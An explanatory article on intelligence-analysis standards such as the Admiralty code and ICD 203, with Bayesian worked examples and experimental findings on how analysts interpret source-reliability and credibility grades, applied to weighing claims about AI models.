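# Intelligence-analysis standards for source reliability and analytic confidence, and their use in assessing AI

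## Where the standards came from and why AI assessment needs something like them

Intelligence-analysis standards are the rules intelligence services follow for judging sources they cannot check and for stating how sure they are of a conclusion. One of the best known, the Admiralty code used by NATO, gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information, such as B2. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets standards for finished analysis, and a companion directive, ICD 206, covers how analysts describe their sources. Both come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies.

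All of these rules deal with the problem of reaching a judgment, often by a deadline, from sources that are partial, secret, self-interested or impossible to check. A satellite photograph shows the roof of a building but not what is under it. An informant may be paid for each report. A foreign ministry's denial may be true, but the ministry would probably have issued it even if it were false. Discarding all such evidence would leave an assessor with almost nothing, but taking it at face value would be worse.

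People who assess AI often work under similar conditions. Suppose a company announces that its unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks, and that its safeguards will prevent misuse of that ability. Nobody outside the company can run the model, and the company gains if customers believe the first claim and regulators believe the second.

The comparison with intelligence work is imperfect because outsiders can test a released model as often as they like, which no analyst could do with a defector's story. But they can test only what the company makes available. For questions about unreleased models, training data or security breaches, assessors still rely largely on testimony, much of it from the company itself.

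### From naval intelligence to ICD 203

The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed its grading code during the Second World War. The code grades the source and the information separately because a reliable source can pass on a false report and an unreliable one can be right.

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, worried about how conclusions were worded. Kent's 1964 article "Words of Estimative Probability" dealt with terms such as "probable", which a writer and a reader can take to mean quite different odds. The article did not cover confidence, meaning how well founded a judgment is, according to a National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI (2024) with information up to April 2019. The paper describes attempts over the following decades as sporadic. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters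 for the analyst's confidence in the source material, but later dropped the experiment. In 1984 an interagency committee, faced with a contentious estimate on Soviet chemical weapons, drew up a table that matched likelihood expressions to numerical ranges.

The rules changed after the failure of a National Intelligence Estimate titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US agencies, completed it in October 2002. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, and the search for the weapons found none. The estimate had attached levels of confidence to its key judgments (the main conclusions at the front), but ODNI's paper counts it among several estimates of those years that never explained what the levels meant. Readers could not tell what would have made the analysts less confident.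 The public version also left out many of the caveats.

By then Congress was also dealing with the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis*, the commission that investigated the attacks had recommended a single director over the whole intelligence effort. Congress created the post in the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Three short sections of the act concern the quality of analysis. One covers alternative analysis, and another gives analysts someone in the new director's office to hear their complaints about politicization or bias.

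The third section had the most influence on what followed. Now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, it required the director to assign one person or office to ensure that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources, and consistent with proper "analytic tradecraft", the profession's term for its working methods. That person or office must regularly review finished products in detail and may not help produce any of them. Under the law, a review should check whether a product uses all available sources, properly describes the quality and reliability of its sources, expresses its uncertainties or confidence, separates intelligence from the analysts' own assumptions and judgments, and includes alternative analyses where appropriate.

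ICD 203 turned that list into instructions for analysts. The director, Mike McConnell, issued it on June 21, 2007. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* highlighted its instruction that nobody distort an assessment to support a policy or political viewpoint. The first version had a gap much like the one in the Iraq estimate. It told analysts to give their level of confidence and the basis for it but did not define the levels, and according to ODNI's paper, the agencies then disagreed about the criteria. After complaints from senior readers, a deputy director issued guidance in 2013 that separated confidence from probability. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the revised directive that James Clapper signed as director on January 2, included the new guidance. According to ODNI's paper, the confusion continued anyway.

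### The version in force

The 2015 text is still the core of the directive, now with two technical amendments. One, which cites an August 2022 memorandum, makes ODNI's analytic ombuds an independent position. The ombuds hears analysts' concerns about bias and politicization. The other amendment requires agency heads to ensure that their analysts are trained in the standards every year. According to ODNI, the director reapproved the standards in June 2023.

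In December 2025, Congress passed the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which added an annual survey of intelligence staff about analytic objectivity. The act also requires the yearly training to be a separate course and to teach analysts how to report a lack of objectivity.

ICD 203 may change. In April 2026 ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* page still listed it, under a notice that intelligence policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". In May the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) proposed writing the standards into statute, which would prevent a future director from weakening them unilaterally. The committee recommended passage in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615* of August 2026. It is therefore worth checking for a newer text before citing ICD 203.

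### What ICD 203 asks for

The directive has five analytic standards, which follow the 2004 act almost word for word. Analysis must be:

1. Objective: analysts stay aware of their own assumptions, guard against bias and consider contrary information.
2. Independent of political consideration: nobody shapes a judgment to suit an audience, an agenda or a policy.
3. Timely: it reaches its readers while they can still act on it.
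4. Based on all available sources: it draws on all relevant information and addresses critical gaps.
5. Sound in tradecraft: it meets the nine tradecraft standards below.

Those nine ask an analytic product, meaning a finished assessment, to do the following:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of the underlying sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty of its major judgments.
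3. Distinguish the underlying information from the analysts' assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyze alternative explanations and outcomes.
5. Address what matters to the reader, including the implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message up front.
7. Explain how its judgments have changed from earlier ones, or that they have not.
8. Make the most accurate judgments possible.
9. Use visual information where it helps.

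The first four standards matter most for assessing AI: sourcing, uncertainty, the line between assumption and evidence, and alternatives. Congress told reviewers to check the same four in 2004. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would go further by requiring a section in each product that explains how analysts handled these four and any change from earlier judgments, except in products of under 300 words and those for the President's Daily Brief. These four presumably get special attention because readers can judge for themselves whether an argument hangs together or a chart is clear, but need to be told if a crucial source had a grudge or the analysts never considered a second explanation.

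The third standard is the least familiar outside the profession. ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions together. When an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills a key gap in the information, analysts should state the assumption and explain what follows if it proves wrong. For instance, an AI assessor who tests a model through a company's public service usually assumes that customers will get the same model next month. That may well be right, but a report that doesn't state the assumption treats it as a finding.

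Under ODNI's eighth standard, accuracy, analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". This rules out satisfying the other standards by describing every weakness in the sources, listing every alternative and then declining to conclude anything. Analysts should also state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome clearly enough for someone to check the judgment later.

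These standards don't bind anyone who assesses AI outside the US intelligence agencies. Even within the agencies, ODNI asks analysts to apply them in a way that fits a product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers, so a two-page warning need not look like a year-long study. Congress and ODNI wrote the standards in response to failures. That history doesn't prove that the standards make analysis more accurate, and whether they prevent further failures has to be tested.

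### From raw report to analytic product

The Admiralty code applies to raw reports and ICD 203 applies to analytic products, though people outside intelligence often confuse the two. A raw report is a single piece of incoming information, such as an informant's account, an intercepted call or a set of photographs. An analytic product draws on many raw reports to answer a question. Different people judge the quality of each.

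Suppose an informant tells a case officer that a factory has switched from making fertilizer to explosives. The officer, or a colleague who handles the reporting, writes up the account. In a service that uses the Admiralty code, someone on the collecting side also grades it. They can choose the letter because they know the informant's record, and they choose the number by comparing the account with what else they know.

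The report and its grade then go to an analyst, who has usually never met the informant and may never learn the informant's name. The analyst reads the account beside satellite images, trade records and other reports, and decides what they support together. ICD 203 applies at this stage. Under it, analysts describe sources in words rather than letter grades. They do this in a source descriptor, a short statement of what affects a source's quality, such as access, motive or expertise, that doesn't name the source. ODNI also "strongly" encourages, but does not require, a source summary statement, which assesses the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together and identifies the ones that matter most to the key judgments.

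A third group judges the finished product. Each agency must run a program that evaluates its own products against the standards, and ODNI reviews products from across the agencies. These reviewers rate the analysis and do not regrade the informant.

AI assessment has equivalents for most of this. A company's safety document, a benchmark score or a former employee's account can serve as a raw report, and a government institute's assessment of what a model can do is an analytic product. But the collecting side is mostly missing. When a company publishes results about its own model, the source has written the raw report and no case officer has noted whether that source exaggerated before, so the assessor has to do the grading as well as the analysis.

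### How far a report should move a belief

A grade or a descriptor is useful only if it changes how much weight a report gets. Probability theory has an exact rule for this, Bayes' theorem, and its simplest form uses odds. Odds compare the chance that a hypothesis is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is that the odds before the evidence (the prior odds), times the likelihood ratio, give the odds after it (the posterior odds):

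$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Here *H* is the hypothesis, *E* is the evidence, and *P(E | H)* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. "Likelihood" is used here in its statistical sense, whereas in ICD 203 it means the probability of an event or development. ICD 203 does not require analysts to do this arithmetic, but the arithmetic makes clear what several of the standards are for.

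An assessor of the company with the unreleased model might start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model can really break into well-defended networks. If it can, the company would very likely announce it, say with probability 90%. If it cannot quite do it, the company might still make the announcement based on a few flattering trials, say with probability 30%. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, so the announcement raises the probability from 20% to about 43%, a large increase that still leaves the claim more likely false than true.

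All of these inputs are guesses, and the 30% is the most open to dispute. An assessor who thinks the company would make the announcement 60% of the time even if the model fell short gets a ratio of only 1.5 and a probability of about 27%. If the company is equally likely to make the announcement either way, the ratio is 1 and the announcement provides no evidence, however confidently it is worded. The choice between 30% and 60% depends on the company's motives and record, which is why the first tradecraft standard is to describe the source.

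Suppose an outside tester then gets access to the model and reports that it succeeded. If such a tester would report success 90% of the time when the ability is real and 5% of the time when it is not, the ratio is 18. The company's announcement, with its original ratio of 3, had already brought the odds to 3 to 4. Multiplying by 18 raises them to 54 to 4, a probability of about 93%. The two ratios can be multiplied only if the tester's finding does not depend on the company's announcement, beyond both being about the same model. If the tester only repeated the company's figures, the second ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 43%.

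## Grading the source and the information separately

The letter in the Admiralty code rates the source's reliability, based mainly on its record. The number rates the information's credibility, meaning how likely the particular report is to be true given everything else known.

Every manual uses much the same labels, but the criteria for assigning them vary. The table below combines the labels from *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)*, a British military doctrine manual, with the criteria for each level from *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024).

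| Grade | Label | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a history of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt on these points; mostly valid information in the past |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubt, but some valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt, but some valid information in the past |
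| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; a history of invalid information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the source |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Other independent sources confirm it; consistent with other information on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | No confirmation; consistent with other information on the subject |
| 3 | Possibly true | No confirmation; agrees with some other information on the subject |
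| 4 | Doubtful | No confirmation; possible; no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | No confirmation; other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the information |

The letter for the source and the number for the information need not match. In the British manual, improbable information from a usually reliable source is B5, and confirmed information from an unreliable source is E1. *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical essay on intelligence from human sources, gives an example of how E1 can arise. Two people who cannot remember a seven-digit code each guess, without any contact, and name the same number. Neither guess has any value as evidence alone, but the chance that the second would match the first by accident is one in ten million. Once an analyst rules out a shared cause, such as both people recalling a well-known taxi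 number, the code is very probably right.

### Grading a single report

The informant who told a case officer that a factory had switched from fertilizer to explosives might be a truck driver who delivers there. The driver might report seeing workers put up blast walls around a warehouse and hearing from a foreman that the plant now makes explosives.

The grader starts by finding the original source of each part of the report. The driver is the source for the walls, but the foreman is the source for the explosives, because the driver is only repeating what the foreman said. If the driver had inferred the explosives from the walls, that claim would be the driver's own interpretation. Icard notes that STANAG 2511, NATO's 2003 agreement on the subject, requires reports to keep facts and interpretations apart.

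The service next considers each source's record. Suppose ten of the driver's twelve earlier reports held up. The driver also had a reason to be in the yard and could easily have seen the walls, so the service grades the driver B. It grades the foreman F because the foreman has never reported to it.

The grader then sets the letters aside and judges each part as if its source were unknown. Satellite photographs from the same month, which are independent of the driver, show new walls around the warehouse, so the first part gets a 1. The only other evidence for the second part is a customs record showing that the factory has bought more nitric acid, which is used in both fertilizer and explosives. The record is consistent with the foreman's story but does not confirm it, so a 3 is about right.

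The analyst therefore receives a B1 about walls and an F3 about explosives. A single B2 for the whole account would have credited an unknown foreman with the driver's good record. Both grades are provisional, and *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* says to review them as further intelligence comes in. An intercepted call about a shipment of explosives could change the 3 to a 1, which would also start a record of the foreman's reliability.

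### Two meanings of the top grade

The driver's report got a 1 because the photographs confirmed it, and STANAG 2511 and the British manual define that grade by confirmation. *From Unreliable Sources* reproduces the 2003 wording, under which a grader gives a 1 only when it is certain that the information comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject. If the grader can't guarantee that independence, but earlier reports are good and numerous enough to establish the point, the grade is 2.

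NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (AJP-2.1, 2016) changed the label for level 1, which is "Completely credible" in the ratification draft. The British manual still uses the earlier label, "Confirmed by other sources". The draft lists the labels without criteria for any level. It also refers to a "collection capability" instead of a source, so that the letter grade can cover a sensor, which is graded on its known accuracy. A standards catalogue now lists AJP-2.1 as inactive.

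The difference matters most for a report with only one source. If the only evidence of a missile on its launcher is a single satellite photograph, the 2003 wording doesn't allow a 1, however clear the photograph is. Under the 2016 wording, a grader who has no doubt about it can give it a 1. The reverse can happen when two informants with poor records, who have never met, report the same unlikely meeting. The 2003 wording allows a 1, but a grader using the 2016 wording has to decide whether the story is completely credible and might stop at 2 or 3.

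Each version has a drawback. "Confirmed" has a definite meaning, that a second source exists, but a report from a spy who is the only person in a position to know can never receive the top grade. This version also mixes two questions, because the top grade depends on a second source while levels 2 to 5 depend on how well a report fits what the service already believes. *From Unreliable Sources* objects to this because existing knowledge determines how probable a claim was beforehand, whereas a second independent source is new evidence that should change the probability.

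"Completely credible" avoids the mixture, but without criteria it records little more than how convinced the grader was. The worst outcome is probably that an analyst mixes up the two and takes an ally's 1 to mean there is a second source when there isn't. The British manual stresses knowing how allies and other agencies evaluate their information, which would help here.

### Reports that nobody can grade

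F and 6 come last on their scales, but they mean there is no basis for judgment. Under STANAG 2511, F is for a source the service has not used before, and E is for one it has used and learned not to trust. A defector from a president's private office would get an F on the first day, and so would a stranger who telephones an embassy. A database that converted the letters into points from 1 to 6 would rank the defector below a known fabricator graded E.

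According to *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)*, an F6 report may still have value, and the analyst has to evaluate it in the context of the question. An F means that nobody has estimated the report's likelihood ratio, not that the ratio is 1, which would make the report worthless as evidence. The analyst can ask how the source would know and why the source is speaking now, and can look for other evidence that should be visible if the claim were true.

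How much effort to put into checking a report depends on the stakes. If an anonymous caller warns that someone has copied an AI company's unreleased model, checking the access logs takes little effort, and ignoring a true warning could do great harm. An F6 report like this may deserve attention before a B2 report about something trivial.

The line between a 4 and a 6 is less clear than the labels suggest. By Icard's criteria, a report is a 4 if it is possible but there is no other information on the subject. Under STANAG 2511, new information is a 6 if it can't be compared with the target's known behavior. The first report of a new kind of weapon could therefore be "doubtful" by Icard's criteria and ungradable under STANAG 2511. A 6 seems the better choice, because "doubtful" suggests evidence against the claim when there is none.

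### What the grades leave out

Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that existing methods hide the subjectivity in evaluation when they should guide it. They object partly to the vocabulary. None of the wordings above gives a figure, so "usually reliable" could mean right 60% of the time or 95%, and two graders who agree completely about a source's record can still choose different letters.

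A single letter also implies that a source's reliability is fixed. Irwin and Mandel point out that it can vary greatly with the type of information and the circumstances of collection. The truck driver may be reliable about deliveries but know no chemistry. An AI company's statements may be reliable when they concern its prices but not when they concern a security breach. NATO asks analysts to consider whether a source had access to the information, but it doesn't grade access separately.

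A service could keep a separate record for each subject a source reports on, but each record would then contain few reports. A source no better than a coin toss would get three out of three reports right one time in eight. *From Unreliable Sources* raises this objection to STANAG 2511, which bases the reliability letter on past performance. Most human sources have too few comparable reports to give a meaningful frequency. One big lie can also destroy trust in a source whose many small reports were true.

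The number has a different weakness, because below level 1 it mostly measures agreement with earlier reports. A false report that repeats the conventional view therefore starts with a better grade than a true report of an unexpected change. According to the essay, Israeli intelligence ignored human sources who warned in 1973 of Egypt's plan to attack. The essay also cites the opposite mistake, in which analysts believed trusted sources about mobile weapons laboratories without considering how implausible the story was. So prior belief has to count for something, but a reader can't tell from a 5 whether the earlier reports were any good.

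The code also doesn't record the route a report took. Irwin and Mandel criticize NATO's standard for failing to distinguish primary from secondary sources. *From Unreliable Sources* suggests multiplying the reliabilities of the links in a chain, where reliability means the share of the original information that survives each link. If the foreman's account preserves 0.5 of the truth and the driver passes on 0.9 of what the foreman said, the result is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The driver's B describes only the last link, and a reliable messenger can't make up for an unreliable original source. In practice, these inputs would be guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the two people's errors are unrelated.

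### Should the two grades be independent?

NATO says graders should rate a source's reliability and the information's credibility independently, so that neither rating influences the other. A Bayesian would object that each should influence the other, because a report from a good source is more likely to be true, and a very implausible report is a reason to trust its source less.

Suppose a service thinks there is an 80% chance that an informant is careful, in which case the informant's answers are right 95% of the time. Otherwise the informant is careless and says "yes" half the time, whatever the truth. The service asks whether a factory makes explosives, and the informant says yes. The effect depends on how likely explosives seemed beforehand:

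| Chance of explosives before the answer | Chance of explosives after it | Chance the informant is careful before | Chance the informant is careful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 80% | 80% |
| 2% | 11% | 80% | 35% |

A "yes" has probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86 if the factory makes explosives and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 6 in both rows, and a "yes" raises the probability of explosives from 50% to 86% in one and from 2% to 11% in the other. In the 2% case, the answer is also good evidence that the informant is careless, because a careful informant would say yes only about 7% of the time, mostly by mistake, while a careless one would still say yes 50% of the time.

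Some Bayesians would not accept that last inference. *From Unreliable Sources* also says that an analyst must combine the two grades. It combines them with Bayes' theorem, treating credibility as the prior probability of the claim and reliability as the probability of getting the report if the claim is true.

But the essay rejects judging a source's reliability by whether its reports agree with those of other sources, because an adversary can plant several false reports that make one another look reliable. That is a strong reason to distrust agreement when the sources might be copying or colluding. The effect in the table still holds, though, because a source who reports something almost impossible has probably made a mistake.

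The best defense of NATO's rule is that keeping the source's record out of the information's number grade prevents double counting. Suppose the odds on a claim are 1 to 4 before a report arrives, and the source's record justifies a likelihood ratio of 6. The analyst should end at 6 to 4, or 60%. Now suppose the grader was impressed by the source and has already given the information a better number to reflect that 60%. The analyst starts from that number, sees the source's good letter grade and multiplies by 6 again, which counts the source's record twice and gives odds of 36 to 4, or 90%.

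That defense supports recording the grades separately, but an analyst still has to combine them, and the code provides no method for deciding, for example, whether a B3 deserves more weight than a C2. Separate grades also don't prevent another kind of double counting. The driver's report about the walls got its 1 because the satellite photographs confirmed it, so an analyst who adds the photographs to the B1 as further evidence counts them twice. Graders could prevent this by naming the reports they used for comparison.

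A service can also learn from surprising reports without mixing the two grades. It can leave the source's letter unchanged while it grades the report, then revise the source's record once events show whether the report was true. The British manual's rule on reviewing grades allows this. The service gives up some information in the meantime, but a source who reports true, unwelcome news does not get a worse letter as well as a bad number.

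### Other ways to grade

The simplest replacement would be a single overall probability that the report is true, which would be 11% for the informant who made the 2% claim. Analysts could use these probabilities to compare a B3 report with a C2 report, and others could check afterwards how often reports given a particular probability turned out to be true. But an analyst could not tell how much of the 11% came from the source and how much from the grader's prior belief, which brings back the risk of double counting. A likelihood ratio would leave out the grader's prior belief, so analysts could apply it to their own prior odds, but many graders would probably find it harder to estimate.

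Irwin and Mandel would replace all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context. Guidelines for a human source might resemble the questions in *From Unreliable Sources* about biases, motives, expertise and what the source thinks the listener wants to hear. A camera would need different guidelines. The essay also discusses a scheme by Tecuci and colleagues, which asks separately about a source's access, understanding, truthfulness, objectivity and powers of observation.

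The essay questions whether understanding belongs on the list, because people can pass on true information that they don't understand or believe. For example, a mole might ask an unwitting colleague to pose as a double agent and give the other side real secrets that the colleague believes are false.

Checklists suit sources with uneven strengths, like the truck driver, and they let the analyst see the grader's reasons. But they take longer to read, and nobody can sort thousands of reports by them. The Admiralty code may have survived in good part because it fits in two characters. The British manual mentions that some organizations compromise with a broad description of the source's nature, access and reporting history.

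Icard keeps the two scales and uses a logic of belief revision to supply the missing rule for combining them. The number for credibility sets a message's initial plausibility, and the letter for source reliability then adjusts it to give a single score. Icard puts credibility first because experiments suggest that intelligence officers already do so, whatever the doctrine requires. When Icard groups each scale into three levels, the nine resulting scores rank messages in the same order as an existing classification of message types.

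Everyone who used the logic would combine the same two grades in the same way, which the code does not ensure. But a match with officers' habits and an existing classification doesn't show that messages with higher scores are more often true. Testing that would require a large set of old reports that are now known to be true or false.

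## What experiments show about how analysts use the grades

Under the Admiralty code, a grader assigns a report a letter and a number, and a reader later uses them to judge whether the report is true. Experiments have studied both steps, but they show much more about how readers interpret the grades than about how graders assign them.

### Assigning the grades

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace published *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment*, a study of the grades on reports in a US Army field exercise. Samet (1975) gives their main figures in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. Many of the reports carried no grades. The letter and number usually matched on those that did. Matching pairs (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 and F6) made up 87% of the graded reports, and 74% of the graded reports were B2.

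Some matching is to be expected, because good sources should send more credible reports than bad ones. Some would occur even if the letter and the number were unrelated, because B and 2 were both so common, but chance can't explain the whole 87%. If 86% of reports had a B and, independently, 86% had a 2, then B2 would make up 0.86 × 0.86, or 74%, and the other matching grades could add at most 2 points. (Any other split that gives 74% for B2 leaves room for even fewer matches.) So at least 11 points of the matching came from a real connection between the two grades. The percentages alone don't show whether the graders let one grade influence the other, against the rule that they should grade separately, or the more reliable sources really did send the more credible reports.

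In either case, a grade that most reports get doesn't help an analyst much. If 74% of graded reports are B2, two picked at random will both be B2 about 55% of the time, and the analyst then can't use the grades to choose between them.

*From Unreliable Sources* quotes Irwin and Mandel's explanation for the habit. They call B2 the "accountability sweet spot", because graders can use it to mark a report as valuable without looking overconfident or uncritical. This is plausible, since a false A1 would be embarrassing and a D4 might lead someone to ask why the grader sent the report. Another possible explanation is that collectors discard weak reports before anyone grades them. A service could test this by having a second person grade the same reports anonymously. If the anonymous grades were much more varied, accountability would be the likelier cause.

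In a follow-up study, Baker and Mace compared grades assigned by officers on an intelligence course with their instructors' answers. According to Samet, the officers differed from the instructors about one time in seven on the letter and about half the time on the number. The instructors' answers weren't necessarily right, so these figures measure disagreement rather than error. Still, disagreeing about half the time on a six-point scale is a lot for people who have just been taught to use it. The number is probably harder to assign because it requires comparing the information with everything else on the subject. Giving officers a flow diagram of simple questions that led to a grade didn't improve their grading.

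Two later experiments used whole messages. The Army Research Institute's *Abstracts of ARI Research Publications, FY 1978* (1980) summarizes both. In the first, Miron, Patten and Halpin had 21 trained and 34 untrained Army intelligence personnel judge 40 reports on 50 rating scales, including the code's two scales. The participants did not distinguish between source reliability and information credibility. Their ratings reflected three qualities that the researchers tentatively named accuracy, relevance and directness.

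Halpin, Moses and Johnson then repeated the exercise with two groups of 28 captains. One group rated 40 messages from the Battle of the Bulge, and the other rated 40 from an invented conflict. The main factors in both groups' ratings were truth and a mixture of relevance, importance and threat.

So the participants merged their judgments of the source and the information, which the code separates. They did distinguish truth from importance, which the code does not grade. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests they did not simply believe the most alarming messages.

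### Turning grades into probabilities

Samet studied how 37 Army captains read the grades. The captains were near the end of a course for intelligence officers, and 21 had used the grades before the course. They did most of the tasks twice, two weeks apart. Samet excluded another 12 officers because some of their answers were incoherent, so the results probably make readers look more consistent than they are.

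In one task, the captains imagined that a computer fault had deleted one of a report's two grades, and they estimated the chance of each possible missing grade. Ten captains gave every grade the same chance, one in six, whatever the surviving grade was. The other 27 expected the two grades to match. For example, they expected information from a C source to be graded 3 most often.

Samet counts the ten as following the Army manual, which told graders to treat the two scales as independent. But grades assigned separately can still be related, and the six grades need not be equally common. The 27 had a better idea of what happened in the field exercise.

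Another task asked for probabilities. The captains read that a report had predicted an attack on their camp the next day, saw its grade, and estimated the chance that the attack would happen. Their average answers were:

| Information credibility | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| 3 | 74% | 67% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
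| 4 | 55% | 48% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| 5 | 38% | 31% | 25% | 19% | 14% |

The credibility number had about twice the effect of the reliability letter. On average, one step down in credibility lowered the probability by about 15 points, and one step down in reliability by about 7. For example, a B3 report got 67%, and lowering either its credibility by one step (B4) or its reliability by two (D3) reduced that to 48%. The code doesn't specify whether a C2 deserves more weight than a B3, but the captains gave the C2 a higher probability, 74%.

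They favored the number in other tasks too. When two reports predicted attacks on different camps, and one had the better letter while the other had the better number, they believed the one with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. When Samet asked which grade they would keep if they could have only one, 35 of the 37 chose the number. Yet officers and instructors had disagreed on the number half the time.

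The letter mattered much more when it appeared alone. Without a number, the captains gave an average of 86% to a report from an A source and 18% to one from an E source, so the odds differed by a factor of about 28. When both reports also had a 3, the averages were 74% and 40%, and the odds differed by a factor of only about 4.

There could be a good reason for this. Most of the captains expected the two grades to match, so they may have assumed that the number already reflected the source's record. Giving the letter its full weight would then have counted that record twice. But if the grader had followed the rule and kept the source's record out of the number, the captains gave the record too little weight. To use the letter properly, a reader needs to know whether the grader followed that rule.

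### The same C3, two decisions

Individual captains' answers varied widely around the averages. Their probabilities ranged from 40% to 80% both for a report marked only "fairly reliable" and for one marked only "possibly true". For full grades, the gap between the highest and lowest answers averaged 45 percentage points. It was narrowest for A1 and widest for E1, where answers ranged from about 35% to 100%. Samet's question didn't include the likelihood of an attack before the report arrived, so each captain had to guess it, which may account for some of the spread.

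The captains agreed much more closely on how to rank the 25 grades. Samet found an average correlation of 0.89 between pairs of captains' rankings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Meeland and Rhyne's *A Confidence Scale for Intelligence Reports* (1967) had already found strong agreement about relative confidence among people who collect, analyze and use intelligence.

Analysts who agree on how the grades rank can decide which report to read first, but they often need more than that to decide what to do. Suppose a contractor tells an AI company that someone has copied one of its unreleased models, and the security team grades the report C3. Shutting down the affected servers would cost $5 million. If the report is true, the shutdown would prevent a further loss of $10 million, so it is worth doing if the report is more than 50% likely to be true.

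One manager takes C3 to mean 45%, so the expected saving is $4.5 million. That is less than the cost, so this manager leaves the servers running. A second manager takes C3 to mean 75%, which raises the expected saving to $7.5 million, and wants to shut them down. Both figures are well within the range of the captains' answers. The managers might agree that C3 is better than D4 and worse than B2, but still argue about the servers without noticing that they interpret C3 differently.

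The security team could have prevented this by writing "about 60%" beside the grade. The estimate might still be wrong, but the managers would be arguing about the same number. Samet went further and recommended replacing both scales with a single probability, while keeping a separate record of each source's reliability. Of the captains, 21 favored a single scale and 16 did not.

However, 31 of the 37 thought the main cause of the code's problems was officers who couldn't assess or interpret the grades correctly. Samet thought the scales themselves were at fault, and the evidence mostly supports this. Training might teach everyone what "fairly reliable" means, but only if someone first defines it precisely. In Samet's quiz on the wording of the labels, even the captains with previous experience scored only 71%.

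### When the letter and number disagree

Individual readers can also be inconsistent. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, describe a comparison between Samet's tasks. In about a third of cases, a captain's choice between two reports either contradicted the probabilities the captain had assigned to those reports or couldn't be checked because the probabilities were equal.

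Mismatched grades may cause the trouble. A1 and E5 are easy to read, but the letter and number in A5 conflict, and a reader might resolve that conflict differently from one day to the next. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues tested this in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (2023) by asking intelligence analysts twice how likely information with a given grade was to be accurate. The analysts' two answers appeared more consistent when the letter and number matched.

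Kelly and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, ran a larger one with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Participants saw the grades without any message and rated each one from 0 to 100 for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and how likely they would be to use the information. They gave each rating twice, except trustworthiness.

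The researchers also changed how they scored inconsistency because they suspected that the earlier result was an artifact of the scoring rule. People rate A1 near 100 and E5 near 0, while they rate mismatched grades nearer the middle. The 2023 rule tended to produce smaller errors for answers near the ends of the scale, which favored A1 and E5 over mismatched grades.

The new rule divides the gap between the two answers by either the larger answer or the distance from the smaller answer to 100, whichever gives the larger error. Someone who answers 48 and then 52 gets an error of 4/52, or 0.08. Someone who answers 94 and then 98 also moves 4 points but gets an error of 4/6, or 0.67.

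With the new rule, the advantage of matching grades disappeared. The analysts were most consistent on partly mismatched grades such as A3, less consistent on A5 and E1, and least consistent on A1 and E5. The public was also most consistent on the partly mismatched grades, but the difference from matching grades was not statistically significant. When Kelly and colleagues rescored the 2023 data, the average error was 0.30 for matching grades, 0.20 for partly mismatched ones and 0.23 for A5 and E1.

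The new rule penalizes answers near the ends of the scale, as the example shows, so it may have replaced one bias with a smaller one in the opposite direction. The result therefore does not show that matching grades confuse people. A fairer test, which Kelly and colleagues also ran on the 2023 data, compares grades that all get ratings near the middle. The error was 0.16 for the matching grade C3, compared with 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. The original suspicion may be right, but the evidence for it is weak, and Kelly and colleagues call it inconclusive.

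### Accurate or trustworthy?

The same study found that the wording of a question can change which report analysts rate higher. The analysts rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5 information. But they rated A5 information as more trustworthy, even though the question was about the trustworthiness of the information and not of the source.

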